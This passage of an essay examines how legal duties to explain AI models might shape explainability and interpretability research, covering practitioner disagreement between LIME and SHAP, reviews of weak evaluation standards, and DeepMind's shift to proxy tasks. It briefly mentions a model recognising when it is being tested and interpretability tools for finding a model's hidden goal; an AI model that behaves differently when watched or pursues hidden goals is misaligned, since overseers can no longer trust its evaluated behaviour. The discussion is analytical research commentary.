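In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for predictions on the COMPAS data and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 33% of cases they preferred one method in general, for example because of its theory or because it was newer. In 32% one explanation fit their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it was an option, and the least popular method in 7.0%.

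These practitioners chose explanations by intuition, which selects for plausibility, and they did so with no regulator watching. One data scientist in the interviews had seen two explanation methods disagree about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against the refusal of a loan. The data scientist said the prediction could be trusted if the bankruptcy had counted for the refusal, but not if it had counted against it. That is sensible if the first explanation is faithful, but if the second is, the data scientist discarded evidence of a serious fault in the model.

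The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners either rely on arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of 14 people. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing the method that was easiest to use, and five had no method. The other two measured how well each explanation matched the model. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but the answers suggest that the profession had no agreed procedure for regulation to corrupt.

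A regulator could respond by requiring explanation methods to agree, but this might not help much. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Dickerson and colleagues (2023) train models so that different methods agree more. A developer who had to show 80% agreement could therefore train for that number. The training may make the model simpler, and its explanations may then really improve, but two methods can also agree on a wrong answer.

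Nahar and colleagues cite two studies from 2020, by Bhatt and colleagues and by Kaur and colleagues, as evidence that explanations inside companies are used mainly by developers, who use them to find faults. This counts somewhat against the prediction, because a developer looking for a bug gains nothing from a false explanation. But Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misunderstood the tools and couldn't use them effectively to find faults. A company may therefore send a regulator the same poor explanations that it uses itself.

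### What drives explanation research

The prediction also applies to the researchers who develop these methods. If legal duties shift effort toward reporting, the GDPR should be a good test case, since it made the "right to explanation" famous. The EU adopted it in 2016 and applied it from 2018, while interest in explainable AI was growing fast.

Other developments in the same years also encouraged research on explainable AI. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a four-year program on explainable AI, meant to help people understand and manage the systems they work with. Deep learning had been replacing simpler models since about 2012, which gave researchers much more to explain. LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, both with free software that made it easy to write a paper applying them. Any of these could explain a rise in publications after 2016, so such a rise would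 be weak evidence of the GDPR's influence. A better test would compare European researchers with others, and explanations of decisions about people, which the law covers, with work on subjects it doesn't cover. If European grants and papers shifted toward decisions about people and those elsewhere didn't, the law would be a likely cause.

Reviews show that researchers often publish explanation methods with little testing. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers that introduced, applied or evaluated such methods. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples, and one in five included a study with users. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, ran a much wider search and found 18,254 papers with relevant keywords.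 Of these, 253 used terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 (0.7% of the total) had actually done a human study.

The figures of one in five and 0.7% differ so much mainly because the reviews count different things. A keyword search picks up many papers that mention explainability without proposing a method, and it can miss studies that describe their participants in unusual terms. Neither figure measures how many papers tested faithfulness, since researchers can test a method against the model without human participants, and a user study may measure only whether people liked the explanation.

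The developer in the refusal case showed a few convincing examples to satisfy a regulator, and researchers did the same to satisfy reviewers and readers. These habits don't support the claim that regulation caused the problem, because the reviews don't compare regulated and unregulated groups. They do mean that the field's usual standard of evidence is too low for a regulator to adopt without accepting weak evidence.

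Mechanistic interpretability grew without any law requiring frontier companies to do it. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, Robert Wiblin says the field went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. People joined because they were curious or worried about AI, and companies paid for the work. A rule that diverted researchers to paperwork would therefore take them away from research they were already doing.

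### DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

That field has since changed direction, also without legal pressure. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by DeepMind's team, describes a shift over the previous year from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on narrower problems. Nanda had come to think the most ambitious version of the project was probably unachievable, because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

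The team now wants most projects to have a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a real safety goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to Anthropic's experiment on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a simple way of altering activations worked better than more complex methods. The team recommends starting with the simplest approach, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and inventing new methods only after these fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but for a limited time and with a proxy task at the end to check whether they learned anything.

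This guards against several of the failures in earlier experiments. A sparse autoencoder with an impressive score looks much less useful if it can't beat a plain prompt at finding a model's hidden goal. The team can also drop a tool that performs poorly. In March 2025 it announced it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after simple probes had done better at detecting harmful requests. A regulator would probably have taken years to remove a method from an approved list.

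But proxy tasks are measures too, and researchers can aim for them at the expense of understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that only observe behavior, yet have to outperform them on the same task. The work that survives is then whatever performs well enough, whether or not it helps anybody understand the model. The essay gives the example of tools that translate a model's activations into sentences. Nobody can trace which part of the activations produced a given sentence, and the output may describe thoughts the model never had.

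Another objection is that important discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* imagines Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The team allows for some curiosity-driven work, which partly answers the objection, but a time limit and a task at the end would still rule out some slow, basic research. Most such research doesn't lead to discoveries as important as Newton's, so the objection supports funding some of it more strongly than it supports rejecting the shift.

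The team is under less pressure to do well on proxy tasks than it would be on a legal test. It chooses its own tasks, can replace one that stops being informative, and doesn't need a good result to release a model. Researchers' careers and budgets may still depend on the results. If the critics are right that even this pressure displaces work aimed at understanding, a regulator who made such tasks a condition of release would do more damage. Researchers can also move away from basic research without regulation, as this team did based on its own judgment of what was working.

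### Money and staff from legal demand

Legal demand might protect work that companies would otherwise cut. A team that can't show a product benefit or a quick safety result is easy to cut when money is short, but its manager could cite a duty to explain models as a reason to keep it. Nahar and colleagues point out that professionals with little power can use even an unenforced rule as grounds for challenging their employer's practices. Such work can also affect the model itself. In credit, the duty to give reasons led Equifax to change its model's design.

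Whether a reporting rule reduces the total amount of interpretability research depends on how many researchers a company hires because of it. Suppose a company has 20 researchers, and a new rule makes each of them spend a fifth of the week on reports. That leaves the equivalent of 16 people studying the model. If the company hires five more, who also spend a fifth of their time on reports, it has the equivalent of 20. If it hires ten instead of five, it has the equivalent of 24. The share of time spent on reports is the same in every case, so a regulator worried about lost effort should look at the total amount of research instead.

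Civil rights law brought employers new staff, but according to the research that Krieger and colleagues review, many employers gave their equal opportunity offices no real authority to change how managers behaved. An interpretability team that can delay a release, or insist on another experiment when a result is ambiguous, would be in a stronger position than those offices. Regulators could ask companies for examples of decisions that the team's findings had changed. They would have to check the examples against dated records, because a company could easily credit the team with a decision it had already made.
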